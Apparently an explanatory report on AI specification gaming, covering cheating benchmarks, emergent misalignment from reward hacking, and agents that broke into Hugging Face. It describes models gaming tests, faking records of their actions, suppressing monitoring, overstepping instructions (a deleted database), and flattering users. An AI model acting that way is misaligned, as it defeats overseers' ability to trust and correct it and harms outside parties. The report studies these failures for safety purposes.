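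Roth and colleagues consider the vague warning the most realistic, because a user can ask for honest work without knowing where the loopholes are. Four of the models cheated about half as often with this warning as with none, while Gemini 3.1 Pro cheated more often. All the rates are lower bounds on gaming in general, because the software monitors only the planted files.

The figures for runs without a warning are harder to interpret. Roth and colleagues say a note in the folder tells agents to keep out, but the note they reproduce only explains what the files are for. A human programmer who found the official solution next to an assignment might well read it. In one run Claude Opus 5 read the tests, said so in its report and offered to redo the work without them. Most people would not call that cheating, but the run counts towards the 30.7 per cent.

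### CheatBench and the newest agents

In *CheatBench*, Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026), mostly from the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, tested models that were current in September 2026. The tasks come from ten fields, including mathematics, protein design, creative writing and board games, and the context of each task makes clear that the agent should do its own work. For example, in a contest to identify where a photograph was taken, the data stored with the image include a reference to a file containing the coordinates. The agent is cheating if it tries to open that file, but not if it only notices the reference.

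Overall cheating scores ranged from 11.2 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5 to 77.9 per cent for Grok 4.7, with GPT-6 Astra at 47 per cent and Gemini 3.8 Flash at 75 per cent. An agent's overall score is a poor guide to how often it cheated in any one field. Opus 5.5 never cheated in five of the ten fields but cheated in 62 per cent of attempts at mathematical research, where it could open another solver's claimed proof. Astra never looked for the existing fix in software repairs, but it cheated every time in tedious calculations that it was supposed to do without code.

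Phan and colleagues also added a short reminder to the instructions of four agents. The table gives their scores to the nearest per cent.

| Agent | No reminder | Told not to cheat | Told to do its own work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 75 | 59 | 80 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 37 | 17 | 22 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46 | 13 | 16 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 47 | 3 | 4 |

Telling Astra "Don't cheat!" removed most of its cheating, but the same instruction had much less effect on Gemini 3.8 Flash. The Astra result is a large change from 2025, when telling o3 not to cheat did almost nothing, though the tasks differ.

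The software around a model also affects how often it cheats. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 cheated in 41.6 per cent of attempts with Meta's own agent software and in 96.6 per cent with a general-purpose alternative. A customer who connects the same model to different tools may get very different behaviour.

It is less clear whether more capable models game their tasks more. On matched tasks, the older GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro found fewer of the planted clues than newer models and used fewer of those they found, although GPT-5 still cheated in 95 per cent of the photograph tasks. Rogero lists other studies with conflicting results. One, by the software company Cursor, found more gaming in more capable models, except among OpenAI's GPT models. Another found the same pattern except among Claude models, and a third found less gaming in more capable models.

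### Cheating on tests of skill

METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In June, METR gave Sol tasks of many lengths to estimate its time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. In some tasks Sol hid code in its trial submissions that revealed the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

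METR normally counts a cheating attempt as a failure, which gave Sol a time horizon of about 11.3 hours. Counting those attempts as successes gave more than 270 hours, far beyond what the tasks can measure reliably. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, but with a margin of error from 13 to 11,400 hours, because several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate then had no results.

None of these methods gives the true figure. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure can understate the model's ability, because it might have been able to do the task honestly, while counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. METR did not consider any of the three numbers robust. It relied on the long-term trend and on other test scores, which OpenAI had supplied, to conclude that Sol was not far ahead of other models. OpenAI also had to approve the post, though METR says it changed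 no conclusions as a result.

*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), also reports cheating in all of AISI's capability tests. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a cheating rate of 14.1 per cent for GPT-5.4 in hacking exercises, where the model has to find a hidden string of text by an intended route. All five models in those exercises, from OpenAI and Anthropic, tried to get round the rules.

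### Whether models know that a shortcut is unwanted

After o3 planned to copy the scorer's answer in the graphics-chip task, METR asked it ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. On some other tasks, it reliably said that its shortcuts were fine. In the graphics-chip task, then, o3 could recognise the problem when asked, but it may not have considered the problem while working, since the question itself might have prompted the thought.

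An example from Phan and colleagues is harder to explain in this way. Claude Opus 5 had to design a protein so that a manager could judge its ability, and a checking program rejected its first seven designs. The agent then found a file of a colleague's designs. It wrote in its reasoning that using them would misrepresent its abilities and that it should not look at them, but it opened the file with its next command.

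Models also justify shortcuts in their reasoning. In the tests by Roth and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro considered whether using the official solution was an exploit and decided that it was valid problem solving. GLM-5.2, told not to read the contents of the folder, reasoned that running the files might still be allowed. In another benchmark, summarised by Rogero, the model explicitly justified its behaviour in its reasoning in 72 per cent of gaming episodes, often by treating the exploit as legitimate.

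AISI's findings are a reason not to rely on models' written reasoning to detect cheating. Data Privacy + Security Insider's *Frontier Model Evaluations Show They Cheat* (2026) reports that models often cheated without mentioning it in their reasoning, and did not reliably report it when asked. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* adds that models asked afterwards about their cheating called it wrong less than half the time. A model that did not call it wrong may have seen nothing wrong with it or may have been covering up, and these results do not distinguish the two.

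The effect of the reminders in CheatBench also has two possible explanations. Astra may have already known that it should do its own work and needed a push to act on it, or it may have learned from the reminder what the user wanted. Researchers from OpenAI and Apollo Research, whose work Rogero describes, used training to give o3 beliefs about what its users and developers wanted, and different beliefs about what its grading program wanted. When the two conflicted, o3 strongly favoured the grader, and more so as training went on. This is some of the best evidence that a model can understand people's wishes and still put a score first.

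Much of this cheating is easy to see, which METR takes as a good sign. It reasons that if OpenAI's monitoring can catch Sol cheating and concealing misbehaviour, it would probably catch something worse. In one incident that OpenAI reported, the model tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour. METR would worry more if future models seemed much better behaved, because they might have learned to avoid detection. In 2025, METR warned that penalising a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating could simply teach it to cheat in ways the monitor misses, which had already happened in some OpenAI experiments.

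### When gaming spreads

Most of the cheating in these tests harms nobody, but it would matter far more if learning to cheat on programming tests made a model behave worse in other ways. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether it does in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025).

The researchers started with a model trained only to predict text and told it about ways to cheat on programming tasks, either in its instructions or through extra training documents. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on programming tasks from Anthropic's own training that they knew were vulnerable to cheating. As they expected, the model learned to cheat. It also began to do things the training had never rewarded. It pretended to share its trainers' aims, cooperated with malicious people in test scenarios, and tried to sabotage code, including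 code for the study itself.

Rogero also reports that ordinary safety training, in which people's judgments of conversations shape the model, removed the bad behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks. A company that tested only the chats would have thought the model was safe. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable worked better. The model still cheated, but the cheating no longer spread to sabotage and deception. One explanation is that a model that cheats against its instructions learns to be a system that breaks rules, whereas a model that has permission learns only how to cheat on the task. Rogero notes that the reason is poorly understood and that the method has gaps.

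The researchers deliberately made cheating likely by describing the tricks and choosing vulnerable tasks, so their study shows that gaming can spread in this way but not how often it happens in commercial models. The study also fills in part of the argument about literal goal pursuit. Skalse and colleagues explain how a flawed reward can produce behaviour nobody wanted on the task itself. MacDiarmid and colleagues' results suggest that a flawed reward can also produce a system that works against people outside that task, which is closer to what the catastrophic scenarios require.

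In an earlier study, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained models on a series of tasks that became steadily easier to game, then gave them the chance to rewrite their own reward. According to *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026), some models rewrote their reward without ever having trained on doing so, but in less than 1 per cent of cases. Retraining the models not to game the easier tasks did not eliminate the behaviour.

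### Steady aims or a hot mess

A system that has learned a bad goal should fail in the same direction again and again. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, examined whether models fail like that or whether they fail incoherently, doing different and often senseless things each time. They divided a model's error on a task into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average result is from the right one, and variance is how much its results differ from one attempt to the next. Incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance.

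Suppose a shop needs 100 crates of milk. An ordering agent that always orders 120 has a bias of 20 and no variance, so its squared error is 400 and its incoherence is zero. Another agent orders 80 crates half the time and 120 the other half. Its average is right, but its variance is 400 and its incoherence is 100 per cent. The two agents have the same average squared error, but the first seems to aim for too much milk, while the second seems confused.

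Hägele and colleagues found that failures became more incoherent the longer models reasoned or acted, in all the tasks and leading models they measured. The effect of model size varied, but in several settings larger, more capable models were more incoherent. Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. This is evidence that today's models do not fail the way the imagined paperclip maximiser does. It is weaker evidence against specification gaming, because an incoherent system can still learn to exploit its training, and they say their results make research on reward hacking relatively more important. Incoherent failures can also do as much harm as deliberate sabotage.

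Measured incoherence also depends on how common a failure is. If a run counts as 1 when the agent cheats and 0 when it doesn't, and the agent cheats with probability p, then the total error is p, the squared bias is p² and the variance is p(1 − p). The incoherence, which is the variance's share of the total error, is therefore 1 − p. By this formula, o3's incoherence was zero on a METR task that it gamed in every run, and 20 per cent on the task that it planned to game in 80 per cent of runs. A model that cheated in 1 per cent of runs would score 99 per cent, even if it always cheated for the same reason. A rare failure therefore scores as incoherent whatever its cause, and a researcher would have to look at what triggers it to tell whether the cause is consistent.

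### Reasons for caution

In October 2026, Uuk and colleagues published a review of 19 studies on whether AI agents might escape human control. They judged reward hacking "weakly plausible", a grade that reflects the quality of the evidence rather than how likely the behaviour is. One of their criticisms is that the experiments are artificial. They question the instructions given to the model in the Palisade chess study, and they note that Denison and colleagues put their models through a training course designed to encourage gaming. They also point to the very low rates in Denison and colleagues' results. Neither study shows how readily models would behave this way in ordinary use.

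That verdict on reward hacking rests on only those two studies, because Uuk and colleagues stopped searching in August 2025. Researchers no longer generally find low rates in tests. Uuk and colleagues' point about artificial settings still applies to much of the work from 2026, since most of it relies on planted loopholes.

A further problem with CheatBench is that honest work cannot succeed in several of its tasks. The checker for one puzzle rejects the correct number of jigsaw pieces and accepts only a planted number. In the writing task, only a near copy of the other candidate's text can match it, and in the drawing contest every valid entry stays in sixth place. Phan and colleagues were careful to make success look possible, so the agents had no obvious reason to think the tasks were broken. Because honest work fails in these tasks, the scores describe agents that have failed repeatedly.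 People also cheat more after repeated failure, which most jobs don't involve.

Changing one sentence in the instructions can also change how often agents cheat. Phan and colleagues repeated someone else's chess test, in which the stated aim was to measure agents' ability to beat the best chess programs in the world, which is impossible by fair play. When they changed the aim to measuring chess ability against other players, the rate of cheating fell from 90 to 15 per cent for GPT-6 Astra and from 30 per cent to zero for Claude Fable 5.1, with 20 games in each case. Some agents may have cheated under the original wording because they took "beat the best program" as a request to use any means.

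The same models can also game tasks at very different rates on different benchmarks. Roth and colleagues ran four of their five models on two other benchmarks. On one, where passing the tests requires code that contradicts the written request, the models gamed 78 to 100 per cent of the tasks. On the other, they gamed at most 2 per cent. GLM-5.2 gamed the most of the four in the planted-folder test and the least on the benchmark with contradictory tests. No single figure can therefore describe how often AI models game their tasks.

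The tests would understate the problem if agents behaved better when they suspected a trap, but this effect does not seem to be large. In CheatBench, agents that voiced such a suspicion cheated in 74.6 per cent of runs, compared with 62.3 per cent for the others. But harder tasks might lead to both more suspicion and more cheating, and agents may suspect a trap without saying so.

The objection about planted loopholes is weaker in cases where nobody planted one. METR wanted to measure Sol's skill and AISI wanted to measure hacking ability, and both ran into cheating that they were trying to prevent. The agents that attacked Hugging Face went outside their test altogether. Cursor used an AI auditor to review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at a standard set of programming problems. Rogero reports that, in the auditor's judgement, the model had retrieved a known solution instead of working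 one out in 63 per cent of the successful attempts. Programmers normally look up fixes, so this figure is better evidence about the worth of the benchmark than about the honesty of the model.

All of these cases are tests. The research group Transluce instead examined records of real users' programming sessions, which had no planted loopholes. It looked for agents that overstated their success or weakened the checks on their work. Rogero reports that Transluce found high rates of both and classed nearly 2 per cent of the sessions in one collection as severe. These figures do not give a rate of deliberate gaming, because an agent that wrongly says its code works may have made an honest mistake.

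## Harm by AI systems that nobody meant to cause

When an AI system cheats on a test, the testers usually get nothing worse than a misleading score. But in July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing cheated by breaking into Hugging Face's servers, although nobody had told them to, and Hugging Face needed about two weeks to make repairs.

On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report on the attack. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published an outside view the same day, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

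### The attack on Hugging Face

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measures whether a model can turn a known flaw in a program into a working attack. In each task the agent has to retrieve a "flag", a piece of secret data that proves it got in. Under the instructions, the agents could use only the flaw named in the task, and any other route would count as a failure. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally stop its models from carrying out such attacks, to measure their full ability. It ran the agents on computers that it had tried to cut off from the internet and from one another.

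Many of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. ExploitGym estimates that the named flaw cannot be used to attack 30 to 40 per cent of the programs. OpenAI reports that 198 of the tasks, or 22 per cent, have never been solved by any model. These unsolved tasks made up 93 per cent of those the agents later discussed with one another.

Starting on 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. On the evening of 8 July, one of them concluded that its task was impossible and left a message where other agents could find it, asking for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted more than 1,100 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be very persistent and never planned to release. The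 rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

The attack began on 10 July, when one agent found working login details that Hugging Face users had left exposed on the internet. Early the next morning it found a way to extract private data from the company's servers. More than 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the message board at that stage then dropped what they were doing to join in, and by the afternoon they were running their own commands on Hugging Face's machines.

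According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on 41 of the servers that run Hugging Face's live service. They gained administrator-level control of part of its infrastructure, took login details and some private data, and downloaded four private collections of code. They changed one of these collections, but the change never reached a released product. They also broke into a system belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, and used it to launch parts of the attack. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió haber perdido el control de sus agentes de IA autónomos* (2026) reports California's estimate, in a lawsuit against OpenAI, that the agents took 17,600 actions against Hugging Face, whose security team spent two weeks repairing the damage.

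The attack faded largely by accident. Early on 12 July a large share of the agents, including the ones coordinating the attack, stopped running at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think something outside the agents shut them down, but they don't know what. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July and disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI did not connect the break-in with its own agents until 20 July.

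There had been earlier signs. Agents in training had been leaving each other notes since May. On 27 June a monitoring tool detected suspicious activity, which OpenAI's staff traced to an ExploitGym run, but they advised that it did not need to be stopped. A week later the agents overloaded a shared software service, causing an outage. OpenAI paused some tests, fixed the flaws it had found and resumed testing on 7 July. Incident responders did not yet understand that agents were communicating with one another.

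### What the agents were trying to do

Within hours of the first message, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task without attacking anything. They could have submitted it, but they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and believed that an automated scorer would review the record of their work and fail any agent that got the flag by the wrong route. Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI used no such check, so a calculated flag would have earned full marks.

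The agents therefore spent days trying to fool a judge that did not exist. Some tried to replace the programs they were meant to attack with easier ones, and others studied ways to alter the records of their own actions. The agents also thought of finding records from earlier runs of the test, which might show how the scoring worked, and guessed that Hugging Face held some.

On both accounts, the agents broke into a company to get a better mark on a test. OpenAI says they were trying to cheat by finding or stealing the solutions, while Wijk and colleagues think that by the time of the attack they mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's explanation may fit the first few days, when agents searched Hugging Face for public material about their tasks. Wijk and colleagues' explanation fits the attack better, because the agents already had the flags and many were confident that their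 tasks had no proper solution to steal.

Wijk and colleagues found that agents realised the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined because they thought it would help the group's research on cheating. The agents also tended to help each other, and some ran experiments almost certain to ruin their own task so that the others could learn from the result. This is odd behaviour for a system that pursues only its own score. OpenAI had trained its models to work with copies of themselves through an official collaboration tool, and the habit seems to have carried over to an unofficial one.

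At least a fifth of the agents that Wijk and colleagues studied showed clear interest in tampering with the record of their actions. About 7 per cent of the records contained faked entries, all apparently small trials. Where the agents gave a reason, it was to trick the automated scorer, and OpenAI found little sign of attempts to fool human reviewers. This is mildly reassuring about the agents' aims, but a faked record can mislead a person as easily as a program.

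### What training had rewarded

After the attack, OpenAI reviewed the training of the models involved and found the same kinds of behaviour there. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It broke into the part of the system that held the original and submitted a copy. In another, an agent had to publish a post on a practice social media site and make the post show a particular time. The agent couldn't set the time through the site, so it took control of the machine and changed the time that way.

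Both agents earned a reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. The check on the copied library covered whether the answer matched but not how the agent had got it, much as the Lego arm's score did not distinguish a flipped brick from a stacked one. OpenAI reports that cheating rose over the training runs behind the attack. In one of those runs, it also found that agents increasingly probed parts of the system they were not supposed to touch, and that the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication between agents rose sharply.

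OpenAI lists two further causes. It had trained the main model to be persistent, which helps with long jobs but meant agents rarely gave up on impossible ones. The more reasoning an agent was allowed, the more likely it was to join the message board. OpenAI also says it is hard to decide which shortcuts to discourage in training, because a clever shortcut is often what a user wants.

This explanation is plausible, and part of it is quite direct, because the model that did most of the damage was trained while agents could already use an unofficial message board and reach the internet, so it had in effect practised. But the evidence comes from OpenAI's review of its own data, and a rise in bad behaviour during training does not prove that the rise caused the attack. Wijk and colleagues did not examine training. The best outside support for the general mechanism is an experiment by MacDiarmid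 and colleagues, in which a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks also began to sabotage code.

In *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) complained that OpenAI's report contained almost none of the models' actual reasoning and treated the problem as mostly prosaic, a view he rejects. The report gives readers only two worked examples and some graphs for checking OpenAI's account of its models' habits.

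### Ignorance, bad instructions or gaming

A careful person given an impossible ExploitGym task would have tried for a while and then reported that it could not be done. The task was at fault, but that does not explain a break-in at another company. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) examines "Difficult tasks without a safe exit" as one factor. Giving models an honest way to stop might have helped a good deal, since Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that permission to skip an impossible task nearly ended gaming in one of their tests.

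Ignorance does not explain much either. The agents had been told which flaw to use, and they often recognised that they were going beyond their task. The one important thing they did not know was that the strict scorer did not exist. If they had known, they would probably have submitted their calculated flags and left Hugging Face alone, but they would still have cheated.

The attack fits Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues' definition of specification gaming, but not the older picture of a genie that grants a wish too literally. The instructions were clear and sensible, and an agent that followed them literally would have done no harm. These agents put the score they expected above their instructions. People who worry about literal-minded machines were still right that a badly measured goal can lead a system to cause harm.

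The agents also collected login details, computing resources and access to other people's systems, because these helped with their aim. This resembles a small-scale case of what the argument that many different goals give a machine reasons to seek power describes. Neither account suggests that they wanted power for its own sake. The agent that had given out the most work on the message board seems to have lost interest in the attack when it yielded nothing about the scorer.

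### How much the investigators could see

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and looked almost entirely at events between 7 and 13 July. OpenAI set the dates and agreed the seven questions with them in advance. The questions did not cover whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how the behaviour arose in training. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published version and limited direct quotations from the models' reasoning to thirty. It did not pay the investigators but gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000.

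METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and Wijk and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote to their report that concern about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some decisions about drafting and redaction. They stand by their conclusions, and say that OpenAI was forthcoming and, apart from what they flag, removed nothing important to their findings.

A less obvious weakness is that the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack, to do most of the reading. There were about 1,300 records, many of them millions of words long. Sol made mistakes that the investigators did not catch for some time, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. They saw no sign that it lied to them but are not confident that they would have noticed.

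The basic counts are fairly reliable, because they come from the messages themselves and the investigators estimate that they had data on a bit over 90 per cent of the activity. The claims about motive are weaker, because they depend on the agents' written reasoning, which has proved an unreliable guide in other tests, and on a model's summaries, which may have been too charitable. Even so, OpenAI and the outside investigators agree on the main point, that the agents were trying to cheat on a test.

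### Other agents that went beyond their tests

Several more incidents became public once companies started looking for them. At the end of July, Mousicos (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic Reveal Their Models Breached Organizations* that Anthropic's models had broken into three organisations. SC Media's *AI agents breach production systems, spread malware in major exploits* describes how an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 model published a malicious software package during a test. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the agent used login details it obtained there to get into that company's systems.

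Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* says that Google and Meta have acknowledged similar incidents. Meta's model got into another company's systems and changed them. Meta, Google and Anthropic all traced their cases to misconfigured tests that were left connected to the internet. The failure at OpenAI was different because its agents worked their way out. An agent that believes it is attacking a practice target may be making an honest mistake about where it is.

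That excuse does not apply to everything Mythos 5 did. Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety Since the Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) describes a review that Anthropic published on 23 October. In an AISI test, the model had to break into a simulated network. When its first attempts failed, it made up identities to press a real person to approve malicious code. Anthropic found that the model was very hard to dissuade from the attack, even after the company told it that it was on the wrong path and was dealing with real developers. Anthropic says its newer models are less likely to behave like this.

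Another of Anthropic's models, Claude Haiku 4.5, made a mistake closer to a lapse of common sense. It had to make up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. On a Philadelphia police page, it submitted a form suggesting that it might have information about an unsolved murder. The police system marked the tip as spam and no investigator saw it. Khaama Press' *Anthropic Reports AI Misbehavior on US Government Websites* adds that nobody had explicitly told the model not to submit forms. Most people would know without being told not to send the police a false tip about a murder for practice.

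According to an earlier version of the same timeline, from Boston 25 News, OpenAI's agents also collected public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau in unexpected ways. Transluce found that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack an Education Department website. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI's agents gained access to foreign government databases holding sensitive health information. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* mentions a hacked Australian government website. If the health allegation is true, it matters more than most of the other incidents, because medical histories, unlike passwords, cannot be changed.

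Nobody outside the companies knows how many such incidents there have been. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were looking into tens of thousands of them. By then, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations that its models might have affected their systems. California says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during tests, and Infobae reports that the state says the company had made only 27 of those cases public. These figures measure different things, so an agent reading a public web page by a forbidden route might appear in one total and not in another. Most of the tens of thousands may be trivial. Anthropic says the incidents it has identified so far had minimal real-world impact.

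According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), the lawsuit notes OpenAI's report in early October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring. A month later, the company published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. California calls the July attack foreseeable, while OpenAI replies that every major AI laboratory has encountered the same problem. In November, OpenAI gave METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire access to its internal models and systems to assess its safety work.

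### Flattery in a released product

All these agents were in tests or training, but millions of people were using ChatGPT when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind it, on 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, praising poor ideas and encouraging their anger or impulsive plans. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later.

OpenAI said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings are a reasonable proxy for usefulness on most questions, but people also tend to like being agreed with. The new signal weakened the influence of OpenAI's main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. As a result, the model moved towards answers that pleased people and away from honest answers that would do them good, much as the insurance company's system had put speed ahead of fairness.

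The update did well in OpenAI's automated tests and in trials with small groups of users. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway. The user trials were unlikely to reveal the problem because they relied on user approval, the same measure that had gone wrong, and users who enjoyed being flattered would have rated the new version highly.

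The GPT-4o update was reward hacking in the narrow sense. The model did what its training had rewarded, without breaking a rule, ignoring an instruction or following a plan. Any harm would also be far harder to see than a break-in. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one conversation in every 100,000 includes flattery that leads somebody to make a seriously bad decision. A service that handles 100 million conversations a day would then cause 1,000 such decisions a day, and few of the people who made them would think to blame the chatbot.

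Nobody has measured how much harm that update did. According to the Associated Press, at least eight states are suing OpenAI over ChatGPT more generally. They allege that it gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia, and pretends to be agreeable and compassionate while preying on vulnerable people and teenagers. These allegations concern much more than one update, but they suggest that a count of unintended harm is likely to miss some cases, since a report about cybersecurity will not include a lonely person whom a chatbot has talked into something foolish.

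The update was also easy to correct. Once people complained, OpenAI went back to the earlier version within days. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's proof relies on this kind of regular revision, which worked here because the harm was gradual and the model did nothing to prevent the correction.

### The deleted database

Some of the worst incidents with AI agents involved no scoring. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software companies, was building an application with a coding agent made by the company Replit. He had told it to make no further changes without his permission, but by his account it then deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies. The agent told him that the data could not be recovered, but he got it back.

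Deleting the database did not help the agent pass a test or please anybody. Shah and colleagues would call this a mistake, and the similar deletion that Schneier and Raghavan describe seems to be one too. But Lemkin had given his agent the relevant instruction in writing, and the agent acted against it, so more knowledge of databases would have helped little.

Software engineers have used the remedies for decades to protect themselves from each other. They keep the live database separate from the one used for experiments, store backups where the person doing the work cannot reach them, and ask for confirmation before anything irreversible. Replit's chief executive apologised, and the company began to separate its customers' test and live databases. These measures work whether an agent is confused or has a reason to do damage, as long as it is not trying to get round them. An agent that is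 trying, like the ones that attacked Hugging Face, will look for ways past them.

### Ineffective or dangerous

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that agents trained to maximise a single score would be more ineffective than dangerous. The idea is appealing because the boat that circled for bonus points raced badly but endangered nobody, and a company would soon dismiss an employee who behaved like that.

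The agents in the Hugging Face attack were ineffective at the job OpenAI had given them. Hundreds of them worked for days to deceive a scorer that did not exist. Wijk and colleagues never saw the agents replace the programs they were supposed to attack, and the agents learned nothing useful about fooling the scorer from breaking into Hugging Face. They would have done better on the test if they had submitted the flags they had on the first night.

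But they were also dangerous, for a related reason. They looked for another way because they could not do the task. Being bad at the assigned task makes a system safer only if it is also bad at everything else it might try. The boat could do little except steer, so when it failed at its real job it went round in circles. An agent that can find flaws in software, run for days and ask hundreds of others for help has many more ways to fail, and some of them involve getting into other people's computers.

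Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that nobody trained these models on a single score. The models gained their general skill by first learning from a vast amount of text and then practising on many kinds of task, each with its own check. This reply keeps the prediction from being refuted, but only by limiting it to systems that companies no longer build. Current agents combine broad ability with a learned habit of satisfying whatever check they face, and we can learn little from the prediction about that combination.

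Their wider argument relied on easy-to-run, low-stakes trials to expose such faults. OpenAI did not release the model that did most of the damage, but the damage happened during the trial. A robot that tries to steal paperclips on its first errand can be stopped at the shop door, but testing whether a model can hack requires giving it the chance to hack, so the test is only as safe as the system that contains the model.

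Evidence from products gives Narayanan and Kapoor more support. OpenAI found in early experiments that its models were more than 100 times less likely to attack computer infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks when they ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. It also found that an automatic reviewer it offers to customers would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the July attack. OpenAI has an interest in these results, and it ran the tests after the attack, when it knew what to look for. If the results are right, a customer's agent is much less likely to do what the test agents did.

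A hundredfold reduction is more reassuring when fewer agents are running and when it takes more of them to do harm. At Hugging Face, a few were enough. One agent found the login details and the first way in, and another was the first to run commands on the servers. Most of the 700 agents arrived after that, because the others had told them it worked.

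## How much AI adds to what malicious people can do

Uplift is how much more a person can do with an AI system than with the tools they already had. A thief who breaks into a company with an AI agent's help, for example, might have got in without it. People committed fraud, spied on each other and built weapons long before chatbots existed, so the case for ranking misuse first depends on uplift being large.

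Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers malicious use of the company's Claude models between December 2025 and August 2026. It defines uplift as how much more harm an attacker caused with AI than they would have without it. Anthropic looks for gains in speed, scale and depth, and an attacker can gain in one without gaining in the others.

### Why a count of crimes does not measure uplift

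Suppose a fraudster takes $100,000 in a year using a chatbot to write all his messages, and would have taken $80,000 writing them himself. A tally of AI-assisted crime would include the full $100,000, but the uplift, meaning the amount AI added, is $20,000. A second man takes $30,000 with the chatbot, and could not have run the scam without it because he doesn't speak his victims' language. He adds less to the tally than the first man, but his uplift is larger because it is the whole $30,000.

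Nobody can observe what a criminal who used AI would have done without it. Researchers can estimate AI's effect by giving it to some people at random and comparing their results with those of the rest, but they can do this only with volunteers and lawful tasks. The evidence therefore consists mostly of records of real criminals, which have no comparison group, and a few of these trials on volunteers.

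How much AI adds also depends on whether the comparison is with a search engine, last year's model or another company's model. In May 2026 Anthropic's filters blocked a request for help with a grant application for research on altering the chikungunya virus. The company traced the request to a platform that secretly resold access to American models. The platform's developer had set it up to send requests to a competitor's model if Claude would refuse them. Claude's refusals limited its own contribution, but they may have done little to reduce the total help that the platform's users got from AI.

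### Fraud and fake images

Americans reported losing $20.877 billion to cybercrime in 2025, in more than a million complaints, according to SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026). The FBI's figure of $893 million in AI-related losses is about 4 per cent of that total, and AI-related complaints were about 2 per cent of all complaints. IC3, the FBI centre that collects the complaints, recorded slightly more, $929 million, in losses to romance scams alone.

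These figures set an upper limit on how much AI added to recorded fraud losses. If none of the AI-related losses would have happened without AI, it raised the total by 4.5 per cent, from about $20 billion to $20.9 billion. The true effect on these cases must be smaller, since some of the scammers would have succeeded without AI. But the limit covers only cases where victims noticed the AI. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* explains that the FBI counted complaints that "referenced AI". Someone who spent months writing to a chatbot he took for a real person would not mention AI in his complaint.

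The average loss per AI-related complaint was roughly twice the average for all complaints, but this does not show that AI doubles what scammers take. Investment scams accounted for $632 million of the AI-related losses, or 71 per cent, compared with 41 per cent of all losses, and they probably take more from each victim with or without AI. The AI figures also can't be compared with those from earlier years, because the FBI's report had never had a section on AI before, according to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*.

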